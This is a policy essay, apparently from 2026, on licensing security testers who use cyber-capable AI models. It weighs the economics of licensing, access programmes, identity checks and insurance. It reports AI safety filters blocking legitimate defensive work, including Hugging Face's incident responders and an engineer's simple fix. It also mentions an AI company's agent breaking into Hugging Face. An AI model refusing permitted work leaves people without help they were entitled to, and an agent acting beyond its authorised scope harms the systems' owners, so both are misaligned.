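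Michael Metzger re-examined Leland's theory in a working paper for the FTC. Metzger agreed that uncertain quality generally creates a market for lemons, but found that a minimum standard might or might not improve it. The same was true of education requirements, even when they helped identify people with more natural ability. Proving that clients can't judge a penetration test is therefore not enough to justify a licence.

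Many licences require training instead of measuring the quality of each job. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, showed how this can still help clients by reducing moral hazard, the temptation to cut corners when the buyer cannot see the work. A tester who has learned to do a thorough job can usually do it with less effort, and so has less to gain by skimping.

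In Shapiro's model, licensing tends to benefit buyers who care a lot about quality at the expense of those who don't. A bank might pay more for a well-trained tester, while a dental practice that wanted a cheap check might go without. Licensing can increase total gains if buyers cannot see how much training a professional has had. If buyers can see this, licensing makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

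This is a problem for supporters of licensing, because clients can already ask testers for certificates. Supporters could answer that a certificate reveals only part of a tester's training. Shapiro also found that under certification, professionals may spend too much on training to stand out, which in some cases makes certification worse than either licensing or no regulation.

### A licence its holder can lose

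An authority that grants a licence can also revoke it. Suppose a licensed tester earns $40,000 a year more than she could in any other job and plans to work for another ten years. Losing the licence would cost her $400,000, ignoring interest. If a shortcut saves her $5,000, a 2% chance of losing the licence is enough to deter her, because the expected loss is $8,000, but a 1% chance is not, because the expected loss is only $4,000. The threat of revocation can therefore influence testers who have too few assets to fear a lawsuit.

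The threat of discipline works only if misconduct is detected, and medical licensing gives reason to doubt that it would be. American boards disciplined about 0.06% of doctors a year between 1963 and 1967 and 0.14% in 1981, according to NBER's *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2009). Most doctors presumably did nothing to deserve discipline, so an offender's chance of punishment was higher than these rates, but they are low enough to suggest that many bad doctors had little to fear. By the mid-1990s the rate had risen eightfold, after the growth of managed care brought more scrutiny of doctors. The Independent Institute, a critic of medical licensing, says boards took limited action because it is hard to police work that outsiders cannot easily observe.

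Security work on a closed AI model is easier to observe because the company that runs the model can record requests and answers. A licensing law could require that company to report suspected misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI can already remove users, but a tester who loses access at one can apply to the other. Revoking the tester's license would end lawful access to both.

Licensing would protect the public only if AI companies checked an up-to-date register. Congress created a national database of disciplined health practitioners in 1986, but very few licensing boards use it more than sporadically, according to *The Fallen Professional*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession. AI companies could run the check automatically whenever a user logs in.

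The threat of revocation deters the tester in the example because she earns $40,000 a year more than she could in another job, and her clients pay the difference. If competition eliminated that difference, losing the licence would hardly hurt her. Anyone who relies on this deterrent must therefore defend some of the extra income that critics of licensing object to.

### Differential access

A 2025 framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, deals more directly with AI. IAPS advises AI companies to use "differential access", which means controlling who can use a model's security capabilities so that defenders have an advantage over attackers. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* summarises three approaches.

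| Approach | Risk from the model | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower | Almost anyone, with active encouragement for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium | Vetted users, with priority for some defenders |
| Deny by default | Highest, such as abilities that match a state's hackers | A few selected defenders |

The framework sorts defenders by maturity (how safely and effectively they could use a model) and by how critical they are to other people. "Keystone defenders", such as Microsoft, rate highly on both. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many power companies, provide essential services but lack the staff to adopt AI tools. "Force multipliers", such as bug bounty hunters and academics, are less critical individually but can find flaws in software that many organisations use.

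A licence open to everyone who qualifies fits the "manage access" approach best. For advanced capabilities, the framework recommends that users have no history of malicious behaviour and meet a basic standard of security. It suggests that access could require regular renewal, as many licences do. It also suggests that an independent body could accredit individual experts, partly because an AI company may have a conflict of interest if an applicant competes with it. That potential conflict is a reason to take some decisions away from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

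Other parts of the framework favour wider access than a demanding licence would allow. One of its example schemes would let potentially tens of thousands of independent researchers use AI to write exploits after identity checks and under closer monitoring. A licence that required years at a testing firm would exclude many of them. According to the framework, if companies restrict a model too tightly, defenders may be unprepared when attackers get similar abilities elsewhere.

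For the most dangerous models, by contrast, an ordinary licence might admit too many people. IAPS suggests that a model's owner could instead run tests for other organisations without letting them use the model. It recommends that governments evaluate models, fund research, publish guidance, promote adoption and reward companies that support important defenders, but it does not recommend licensing users. Its framework therefore supports vetting more strongly than an occupational licence.

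### Hacking is already a crime

Critics can reasonably ask what a licence would add to existing criminal law. Someone willing to risk prison for attacking a hospital is unlikely to worry about an extra penalty for doing it without a licence.

Police usually investigate after an attack, and they may never reach an attacker in another country. A licensing law could act earlier by barring AI companies from supplying cyber-permissive models to unlicensed users. Some British police leaders also think current law is insufficient. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reports that the heads of two policing agencies cited the prosecution over a hack of Transport for London as evidence that new orders are needed.

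Licensing could also deal with carelessness, which criminal law is poorly suited to handle. A tester who leaves an agent running overnight may have the client's permission and no wish to harm anyone. Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, an assumption that AI agents now challenge, according to *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026). *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to hold AI companies liable for their agents' hacks under the existing computer-fraud statute, FTC rules or a new law. A licensing authority could punish a tester for failing to supervise an agent without proving that the tester intended a crime. It could punish an AI company for a break-in by the company's own agents, like the one at Hugging Face, only if the licensing law also covered developers.

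The case for licensing is weaker for protecting against deliberate attackers. They are already willing to break the law, so a licensing requirement will stop them only if it prevents them from getting the tools. It will not do that if they can steal a licensed tester's account or use an open-weight model instead.

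## The case that licensing would entrench incumbents

If licensed testers earn $40,000 a year more than they could in other jobs, they have a strong reason to hold on to their licences and lobby to keep them scarce. The economists Milton Friedman and George Stigler used this kind of incentive to explain why rules meant to protect the public often protect established sellers. Critics of the AI companies' access programmes now make similar arguments about security work.

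### Why a few sellers can defeat many buyers

Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, described licensing as a monopoly that governments create and support. He thought that sellers who agree to raise prices usually fail unless the state helps them. Suppose ten testing firms agree to charge $30,000 for a test that used to cost $20,000. A new firm could break the agreement by entering the market and charging $25,000, but a licensing law could keep that firm out.

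New York limited the number of taxis, and in Friedman's time the right to run one sold for $20,000 to $25,000. That price roughly measured what the limit was worth to an owner. It also gave new owners a reason to defend the limit, because someone who had just paid $25,000 would lose most of it if the city let anyone run a taxi.

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, asked why industries seek restrictions from governments instead of money. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that new refiners would have claimed a share of the cash. He also predicted that every industry or occupation with enough political power would try to control entry.

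Voters could in principle stop this, but they rarely vote on a single rule. They elect representatives who decide many matters at once, and they have little reason to study a rule that costs each of them only a little. Suppose 200 established firms each test 100 clients a year, and a licensing law lets them add $500 to the price of a test. Each firm gains $50,000 a year, while each client loses $500, which is too little to justify hiring a lobbyist. If every firm gave a fifth of one year's gain, they could fund a $2 million campaign for the law. The 20,000 client organisations would together lose $10 million a year, but to resist the law they would have to find one another and share the cost.

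Friedman also believed that the push for licensing usually comes from members of the trade, according to *Chapters 9-10*, a SuperSummary study guide to his book. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, a chapter in an old volume from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, offers informal evidence from Illinois, where complaints about unlicensed practitioners did not come from consumers.

Stigler's own evidence was thin. ProMarket, an economics publication, calls it crude and notes that he relied on two brief case studies, of trucking and occupational licensing. In the trucking study, he found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where more farmers owned them and where trucks competed less with railways. He also found heavier limits in states with better roads, which is what a legislature concerned only with the public would choose. But concern for the public doesn't easily explain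 the rules in Texas and Louisiana, which limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Serving more stations might let a truck take more business from the railway, but it wouldn't increase the damage to the road.

Testing firms with large staffs could seek a similar rule against cheaper AI-run tests, such as one requiring a licensed person to approve every step. That could be a sensible precaution, or it could add $5,000 to a rival's costs without preventing any accidents.

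The economist Sam Peltzman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), accepted that Stigler's theory fits trucking and occupational licensing but found that it has trouble with newer kinds of regulation, such as environmental rules. A licence for AI-enabled security work that limited the number of firms would be close to the old trucking rules, while one that required holders to supervise agents and carry insurance would be closer to a pollution rule.

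Security work also differs from Stigler's examples because some of its buyers are powerful. A large bank employs lobbyists and would notice if the price of its tests doubled. AI companies also have a reason to oppose a very restrictive licence, because it would leave them with fewer customers. The buyers least able to resist would be small organisations, such as a dental practice that wants one cheap test a year.

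### Credentials and compliance costs

A licence that required two years' supervised work would let incumbents control the supply of their own competitors. If 200 firms each hired one trainee a year, at most 200 people a year could enter the profession, however many could pass the exam. This could happen without collusion if each firm decided that it did not need a second trainee. Anthropic's rule that some small firms must be at least a year old is a milder barrier, because a firm can satisfy it by waiting.

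Fixed costs favour larger firms even if the rules are the same for everyone. Suppose a licence requires secure storage, an annual audit and a part-time compliance officer, costing $60,000 a year in total, and every firm charges $20,000 for a test. Each firm would need the revenue from three tests to cover the licence, which is a larger share of a small firm's income than of a large firm's.

| | Tests a year | Compliance cost per test | Share of the price |
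|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | 1,000 | $60 | 0.3% |
| Two-person firm | 20 | $3,000 | 15% |

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this argument about AI access in general. Larger firms can pay for lawyers, lobbyists and public relations staff more easily than start-ups can. Delay is a further burden. Stigler cited a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5% to 6% more than gas sold within a state, because federal reviews were expensive and slow.

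But Stigler also noticed that politics often favours smaller firms over larger ones. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily consumption, and the percentage fell as refineries got bigger. A legislature might therefore charge two-person testing firms lower fees or give them simpler audits. People who have not yet started a firm have the least influence, because they have no trade association and may not know that the rule will affect them.

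### Who may sell AI-based services

A licensing law could also determine who may build a cyber-permissive model into a product. OpenAI already makes this decision for its own models through a partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) named these members in August:

| Type of firm | Members named |
|---|---|
| Consultancies and IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant, EY, IBM, KPMG, PwC |
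| Security specialists | NCC Group, SpecterOps |
| Technology companies | Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos |

By September the partners offered more than 35 products and services. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, a later description of the programme, features 16 products, mostly from well-known security vendors such as Check Point, Darktrace and Zscaler. It also includes HackerOne, whose platform connects companies with bug bounty hunters.

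Partners get help from OpenAI's engineers and a chance to influence what the company builds next. OpenAI tells them they can "create differentiated offerings", meaning they can sell something their competitors do not. Customers receive the results, but only the partner has access to the model. A customer that wants the same test next year must therefore return to a partner, find a supplier with other tools, or qualify for access itself.

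Any security firm can submit an interest form. OpenAI contacts those whose workflows it considers a good fit, but does not guarantee admission or access to a model. That gives OpenAI wide discretion over who can sell these products.

These lists do not show that OpenAI turns small firms away. It may feature famous partners because they make better publicity, and it does not publish how many firms it refuses. Starting with Accenture or Cisco is also practical, since they already serve thousands of organisations. A law that allowed only approved partners to sell AI-based tests would have a much larger effect, because a firm that OpenAI ignored could not build its product on another model.

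### Experience that only members can gain

Firms with early access can also learn to use the models before their rivals do. After Palo Alto Networks and Oracle got access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release included more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. Anthropic has an interest in advertising such successes, and some of the gain may have come from the extra staff and attention the companies gave the project.

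This advantage could reinforce itself. A firm with a powerful model can find more new flaws and earn more public credits for them, and Anthropic accepts a recent credit as evidence for granting higher access. A licensing board could make the problem worse by requiring experience with the restricted models. If it required 500 hours of such work, for example, a newcomer would first have to work for a licence holder.

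Newcomers used to learn much of the trade for free. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* describes how researchers published attack techniques and tools, others improved them, and junior practitioners learned from the results. IBM suggests that experts may be starting to share less, though its concern is AI training data rather than licensing. If beginners had less to learn from on their own, a licence that required time at an established firm would do more harm.

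### Lobbying the companies

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios argued that security companies had long competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also competed on access to models. A firm that hires someone to win over Anthropic's staff is practising a kind of rent-seeking, even though no government is involved.

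R Street argues that tiered access "picks winners and losers" whether a company or a regulator chooses who gets it. It notes that Glasswing's early members were mostly large, well-known companies, and that many of them also got early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. It worries that firms will spend money on staying in favour with whoever grants access instead of on research and better security. R Street would let the market determine who gets access, so it would oppose a government licence as well as much of what the AI companies do now.

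A licence with published criteria might reduce this lobbying. If everyone who passed an exam received a licence, firms would have no reason to lobby the official who issued it, but they would have more reason to lobby the people who wrote the exam. A small change to the criteria, such as accepting only one organisation's certificate, could be worth millions to that organisation and to the firms whose staff already held it.

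R Street also argues that restrictions do little to hinder attackers because freely available models are nearly as good. It cites tests by Aisle, a company that sells help with fixing vulnerabilities, in which all eight open-weight models detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. Aisle gave the models the relevant code, which made the task easier than searching an entire operating system for the flaw.

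This claim is hard to reconcile with R Street's complaint about winners and losers. If a free model were just as useful, a testing firm would lose little by being left out of Glasswing. Stigler similarly observed that bus companies gain less from limits on entry if their passengers can share cars. Incumbents would therefore benefit most from a licence when the restricted models are much better than the free ones, which is also when the public has the most reason to worry about misuse.

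### People whom the filters stopped

Security researchers began complaining soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. Matt Suiche, an experienced researcher, told TechCrunch that even a request for secure code could trigger a switch from Fable to an older model. He guessed that the filter was reacting to keywords, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* summarizes a July TechCrunch report that such limits were hindering both network defenders and researchers who study attacks.

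The filters also affect people who don't work in security. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for simple security problems in a product he was building. Claude found one that could be fixed with a single line of code, but Anthropic's safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer objected to the exemption process, which included waiting several business days, showing an ID and giving up special limits on how long Anthropic keeps customers' data. He did not report that Anthropic had refused him an exemption.

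Legislators would have to decide whether an engineer like this needs a licence. If a licensing law covered all use of AI to find vulnerabilities, millions of programmers might have to hire a licensed tester for work they could do themselves, which would be very profitable for testing firms. A law limited to selling penetration tests or to writing exploits would avoid much of this problem.

In the most serious documented case, Hugging Face's responders needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July break-in, but the leading models' filters blocked requests that contained evidence from the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company advised other defenders to prepare such a model in advance, but wrote that its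 experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

That option is less practical for an ordinary company. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that most security teams cannot afford the computers and specialists to run a leading model themselves. Cisco sells security services and is one of OpenAI's partners, so it benefits if customers agree.

Soni and Singh report in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US* that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its access programme after the incident. They also quote Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst, who thought AI companies should change how they allocate access instead of simply removing the filters. Licensing could be one way to do that, but a licence would have helped Hugging Face only if someone on its staff had already held one. A company that suffers one serious attack in ten years may not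 keep a licensed specialist, and would then have to hire an established firm in the middle of an emergency. A law could avoid this by giving temporary access to any verified organisation under attack.

### From exclusion to market power

Proving entrenchment would require evidence about prices, new firms or market shares. Being blocked from a model does not prove that someone else has gained market power. Hugging Face was not trying to sell security tests, and the filters that stopped Suiche applied to everyone using the public version of Fable.

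| Possible barrier | Documented | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Anthropic asks firms for evidence that some new ones lack | Fewer people start testing firms |
| Compliance costs | Applicants must wait, prove their identity and accept data rules | Small firms raise prices or close |
| Control over sellers | OpenAI chooses its partners, and most of those it names are established firms | Partners take customers from excluded firms |
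| Experience | Anthropic reports faster patching by some early members | Excluded firms never catch up |

Axios suggested watching whether firms with access would outperform the rest, but did not report that they had. The access programmes are less than a year old, so there has been little time for firms to fail or for prices to change. A useful study would compare firms that narrowly qualified for Red Team Access with firms that narrowly missed it. If the approved firms gained clients over the next two years while the others lost them, the prediction would be much more credible.

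Jaya Baloo, an executive at Aisle, expects restrictions on access to harm small firms and public bodies most. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she argues that large organisations can make up for a missing tool by assigning more people, while smaller ones need AI because they are short of staff. She concedes that restrictions can slow the spread of dangerous skills and reduce the number of capable attackers. Her point about staffing is plausible, even though Aisle would benefit from wider access.

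### Subsidies and easier access

In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI responded to part of this concern by committing $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, which it hopes defenders will use within six months. It is giving priority to water and electricity companies, local governments, smaller banks, charities and open-source maintainers. When OpenAI announced the commitment in September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had access to Daybreak.

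The subsidy might weaken established testing firms. A small water company that can check its own code with Daybreak has less need to pay a consultant. But the subsidy is mainly for organisations that defend their own systems, so it is less help to a two-person firm that wants to compete with PwC. OpenAI has also committed its own services, so the subsidy's value depends partly on what OpenAI charges for them. If the subsidy ended after six months, an organisation that relied on Daybreak would have to pay the full price or switch.

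Daybreak Blue, the broad entry tier, is a second answer to the charge of exclusion, because individuals can apply for it. It covers incident response, code review and the search for vulnerabilities. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio thought it closed the gap that had left Hugging Face's staff without help (Poireault, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). That is probably true for organisations that apply before they are attacked. But Blue barely reduced refusals of the more sensitive requests that penetration testers make, so it helps an engineer fixing his own product much more than a newcomer who wants to sell penetration tests.

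### Finding flaws and fixing them

Exclusion from a model that finds vulnerabilities matters less to the public if nobody has time to repair what it finds. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, set aside the duplicates and withdrawn entries and counted the rest. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the result:

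| Status in the ledger | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher total than Garrity, with 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported listed as patched on its disclosure dashboard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while Garrity counted only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

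The backlog is growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that between 8 September and 2 November the public ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 more fixes. Some reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic did not describe vulnerabilities.

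AI can help repair software flaws, but access to it does not guarantee good repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models with vetted access, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to fix six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without breaking something else. Newer models may do better, but the researchers concluded that skilled engineers who know the software still need to supervise the work.

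If repair is the bottleneck, giving another thousand people a model that finds flaws might mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws. Supporters of restricted access can use this to answer R Street's claim that every excluded defender leaves the public less safe. However, the ledger covers flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It leaves out fixes that Glasswing partners make to their own products, and Palo Alto Networks and Oracle seem to have had the staff to make many of those fixes.

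The shortage of repairs also does little to help a newcomer compete. A bank that needs a penetration test will still prefer the firm that can find more flaws, even if the bank's engineers take months to fix them. The VulnCheck count is therefore stronger evidence against the argument that restricted access harms public security than against the argument that it favours incumbents.

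## The case for identity checks under public rules instead of a professional licence

When OpenAI widened its access programme in April 2026, it wrote that it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use". It planned to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate decisions over time instead of having staff make them one by one. It reasoned that a model's risk depends partly on who uses it and how much access they have.

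A legislature could turn this principle into a public rule. Anyone who proved their identity, stated a lawful purpose and let the AI company record their use would get a cyber-permissive model. They would not have to pass an exam or work for an approved employer, and there would be no quota. The two founders with the six-month-old firm would qualify as soon as they showed their ID and named a client who had consented to a test. People who refused the check would still lose a lot, because the safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

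The stated purpose would have to be specific enough to check. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example using a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. For a verified user, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which required stronger verification and an approved scope of use, built a tool for attacking live targets and used it to break into a test server. A public rule could make help with attacking a live address depend on the written consent of the address's owner rather than on who employs the tester.

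The rule would also have to cover what approved users receive. Verified testers complain that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI has already departed from its own principle by closing Daybreak Red to individual applicants. A company can change its criteria whenever it likes, which is the main reason to put them in law.

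### Lessons from vulnerability disclosure

Aspen Digital's *Responsible Advanced Access* (2026), a paper by four employees of the American telecoms company Comcast, compares access to these models with the older problem of what should happen when a stranger finds a flaw in a company's software. At first there were no consistent rules. Some researchers published flaws immediately, some companies denied the flaws existed, and other companies tried to punish or silence the people who reported them.

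Carnegie Mellon University set up a coordination centre for computer emergencies in the late 1980s, and similar teams followed. The teams joined in FIRST and helped turn the custom of telling a software's maker about a flaw before telling anyone else into an international standard, now called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Aspen Digital credits this practice with speeding up security work and leading to legal protection for researchers and a market for bug bounties, but gives no figures.

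The paper warns of similar disorder if each AI company chooses its own users. No AI company knows all the software that runs power grids and phone networks, so each may overlook whole industries. Firms that are left out cannot tell whether the AI company considered them dangerous, considered them unimportant, or did not know anyone there. They may also lose customers to rivals with access. AI companies may also release new abilities faster than defenders can use them.

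Aspen Digital therefore wants a public framework that sets out who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and who defines the rules and the penalties for breaking them. It thinks existing bodies could coordinate the process without "heavy regulation or new licensing regimes".

However, its eligibility rule is much narrower than an identity check. It favours organisations whose failure would threaten national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology is unusually well placed to find important flaws. Comcast, which RSAC's *Rethinking Cyber Risk in the Age of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions was a member of Project Glasswing, would probably qualify. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the IAPS framework for differential access, goes further and counts market share and number of users among the signs that a defender is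 critical. Publishing such criteria would make access more predictable, but the two founders would still be among the last to get it.

The comparison with disclosure supports wider access than the Comcast paper recommends. Disclosure rules govern what people do with a flaw after they find it, and a teenage hobbyist follows the same procedure as an engineer at Google. The comparison is imperfect, though, because someone who reports a flaw has already found it, while someone who applies to use a model may go on to find many flaws. That gives more reason to check applicants before giving them access.

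*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, explains why the hobbyist might matter. It accepts that the makers of the most widely used software should get access early. But Mythos is probably weakest on software unlike its training data, such as the code in medical devices and industrial machinery. An attacker who understood one of those systems could make up for that weakness, and fifty large companies may employ nobody who knows it as well. An engineer who has spent twenty years repairing infusion pumps might be the best person to test them, but might fail an exam in penetration testing.

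### Ball's objection to informal licensing

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objects to government control without published rules. In May 2026 he wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that Anthropic had apparently asked the White House for permission to give Mythos to more operators of critical infrastructure, and that the White House had refused. Officials followed no formal process and relied on no particular law. He called this "basically a licensing regime".

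Ball returned to the subject in June, after Executive Order 14409 and the export controls. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. He was writing about permission to release models, but by refusing permission, the White House also decided which defenders could use a model.

He also thinks governments have a conflict of interest. A software company normally wants to find and fix the flaws in its products, while a government sometimes wants to keep a flaw secret so that its spies can use it. Suppose an intelligence agency is reading a foreign ministry's email through an unpublished flaw in a router. A tester with a powerful model might find the flaw and get it fixed. If the agency had a say in who received the model, it would have a reason to delay the tester's access, and secrecy rules might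 excuse it from explaining the delay.

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to disclose, and Ball knows of no equivalent in China, Russia or Iran. He wants the American government to keep its ability to hack but would accept losing some of it in exchange for safer software.

Ball gives no example of officials withholding a model to protect a flaw. His argument is strongest against a role for the NSA, which collects intelligence, and weaker against a civilian office that applied published criteria. He may also be too generous to software companies. According to Aspen Digital, some of them used to deny flaws that outsiders had found.

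Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for IAPS, want the government to do more, and recommend agreements that would guarantee access for priority agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators. They point out that officials have classified information about threats and know which systems federal agencies depend on, while AI companies see only part of this. Their proposal need not conflict with Ball's argument, because a government could guarantee a water company access to a model without having the power to refuse access to a freelance tester.

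### Private verifiers under public oversight

Ball would have private, nonpartisan bodies do much of the checking of AI companies, under government licence and supervision. These bodies could pay experts more than a government agency can, buy computing power faster, and perhaps win more trust abroad. They would first audit whether each AI company followed its own published safety framework. The government could require certification, or it could reward certified companies with government contracts or some protection from lawsuits. An uncertified company might also struggle to buy insurance.

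A company could write itself an easy framework and then pass the audit. Ball accepts this criticism, but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, and that verifiers would learn enough from their audits to help write a better one. He has an interest in the idea because he is affiliated with Fathom, a non-profit that has worked on such legislation, and was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the June essay.

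California has since passed a voluntary version. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". AI companies do not have to hire one. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors, and that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement.

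Verifiers could audit access decisions in the same way, although neither Ball's proposal nor the California law deals with vetting testers. Suppose a law entitled every verified adult with a client's written consent to an answer within five days. A verifier could pick 200 refused applications at random and count how many had met the published criteria. If 30 had, about 15% of the company's refusals were probably wrong, and the regulator could order it to reopen them. Verifiers could also check a tester's identity once on behalf of every AI company, so a small firm would not have to repeat the process.

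This arrangement still requires a licence, but for a handful of verifiers rather than thousands of testers. Established verifiers might try to capture their regulator too. If they succeeded, AI companies would pay more for audits, but newcomers could still work as testers.

### Registration, certification, insurance and licensing compared

Another way to control risky work without an exam is to make testers legally liable for the damage they cause and require them to carry insurance or post a bond. A bond is a sum of money that the tester, or a guarantor the tester pays, would forfeit if the tester caused harm.

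| Instrument | Who is excluded | What deters misuse | What it costs a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, with recorded use | People who cannot or will not prove their identity | The chance that investigators trace an attack to a real name | A few days' wait and some privacy |
| Certification | Nobody, by law | Losing the credential | Course and exam fees, if clients expect a certificate |
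| Insurance or a bond, with liability | People whom no insurer or guarantor will accept | Higher premiums or a forfeited bond | A yearly premium, probably higher without a track record |
| Occupational licence | Everyone without the required training, exam or experience | Losing the right to work, and prosecution for working without it | Fees, plus months or years of lost income |

Insurance is aimed mainly at careless testers, whereas registration is aimed mainly at criminals. In the earlier example, a tester could save $1,000 by leaving an agent unsupervised overnight, at an average cost to outsiders of $5,000. An insurer that covered the damage would have to charge at least $5,000 for the night, so the tester would do better to stay and watch the agent. The insurer would need to know when agents ran unsupervised, which it could learn from the AI company's usage records.

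Insurance can still favour incumbents, because a flat yearly premium takes a larger share of a small firm's income. Charging per test would remove most of that difference. A new firm would probably still pay more until it had a safety record, but it could start work on its first day.

Supporters of an occupational licence can fairly object that insurance pays only after the harm is done. Compensation would not have restored the operations that London's hospitals cancelled in 2024. Registration and insurance also don't show whether a test was thorough, so clients who care about that would still have to rely on certificates or reputation.

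### Stolen and borrowed identities

A criminal could steal a verified tester's account, rent one, or pay somebody with a clean record to apply. InfoStealers' *The Pulling of Mythos Offline*, a vendor's blog post from June, predicts that bank-style identity checks will fail to stop cybercriminals. The post is weak evidence, but the danger is real because a verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

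To prevent account theft, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on phishing protection since 1 June 2026. This does little to stop a tester from willingly lending an account. Limiting each account to named systems would help more, because a borrower who wanted to attack a hospital would first have to forge the hospital's consent. Investigators could then use the usage records to find a real person to question.

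An occupational licence has the same weakness, because a thief can steal a licensed tester's account too. A licence does give testers more to lose if they lend their accounts. But a law could also deter lending by banning anyone who does it from every AI company's programme, without requiring testers to sit an exam.

### Researchers in distrusted countries

Identity checks reveal where applicants come from, which makes it easy to exclude whole nationalities. The June export controls excluded even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, reports that security experts quickly called for the controls to be lifted. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends a less drastic approach, in which AI companies check an organisation's location, ownership and suppliers for ties to hostile countries. An honest researcher in such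 a country can do little to change any of these.

Exclusion may also send people to other suppliers. Louise Marie Hurel argues in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that American restrictions encourage other countries to rely on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. She asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it.

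The best reply to the objection may be that a law could automatically exclude only the people and organisations on a published sanctions list. The AI company would have to explain any other refusal individually, and the applicant could appeal to somebody outside the company. This would help a tester in Kenya or France much more than one in Russia, because some governments can force their citizens to hand over what they find, and an honest applicant has no way to prove that this will not happen.

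### The privacy of recorded work

Usage records may contain a client's code, its passwords and descriptions of unfixed flaws. InternetUA reports that an unknown vulnerability can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit company Crowdfense, said his colleagues use leading cloud models mainly to work out how programs function, but look for vulnerabilities and write exploits on local systems so that the material never leaves the company's control.

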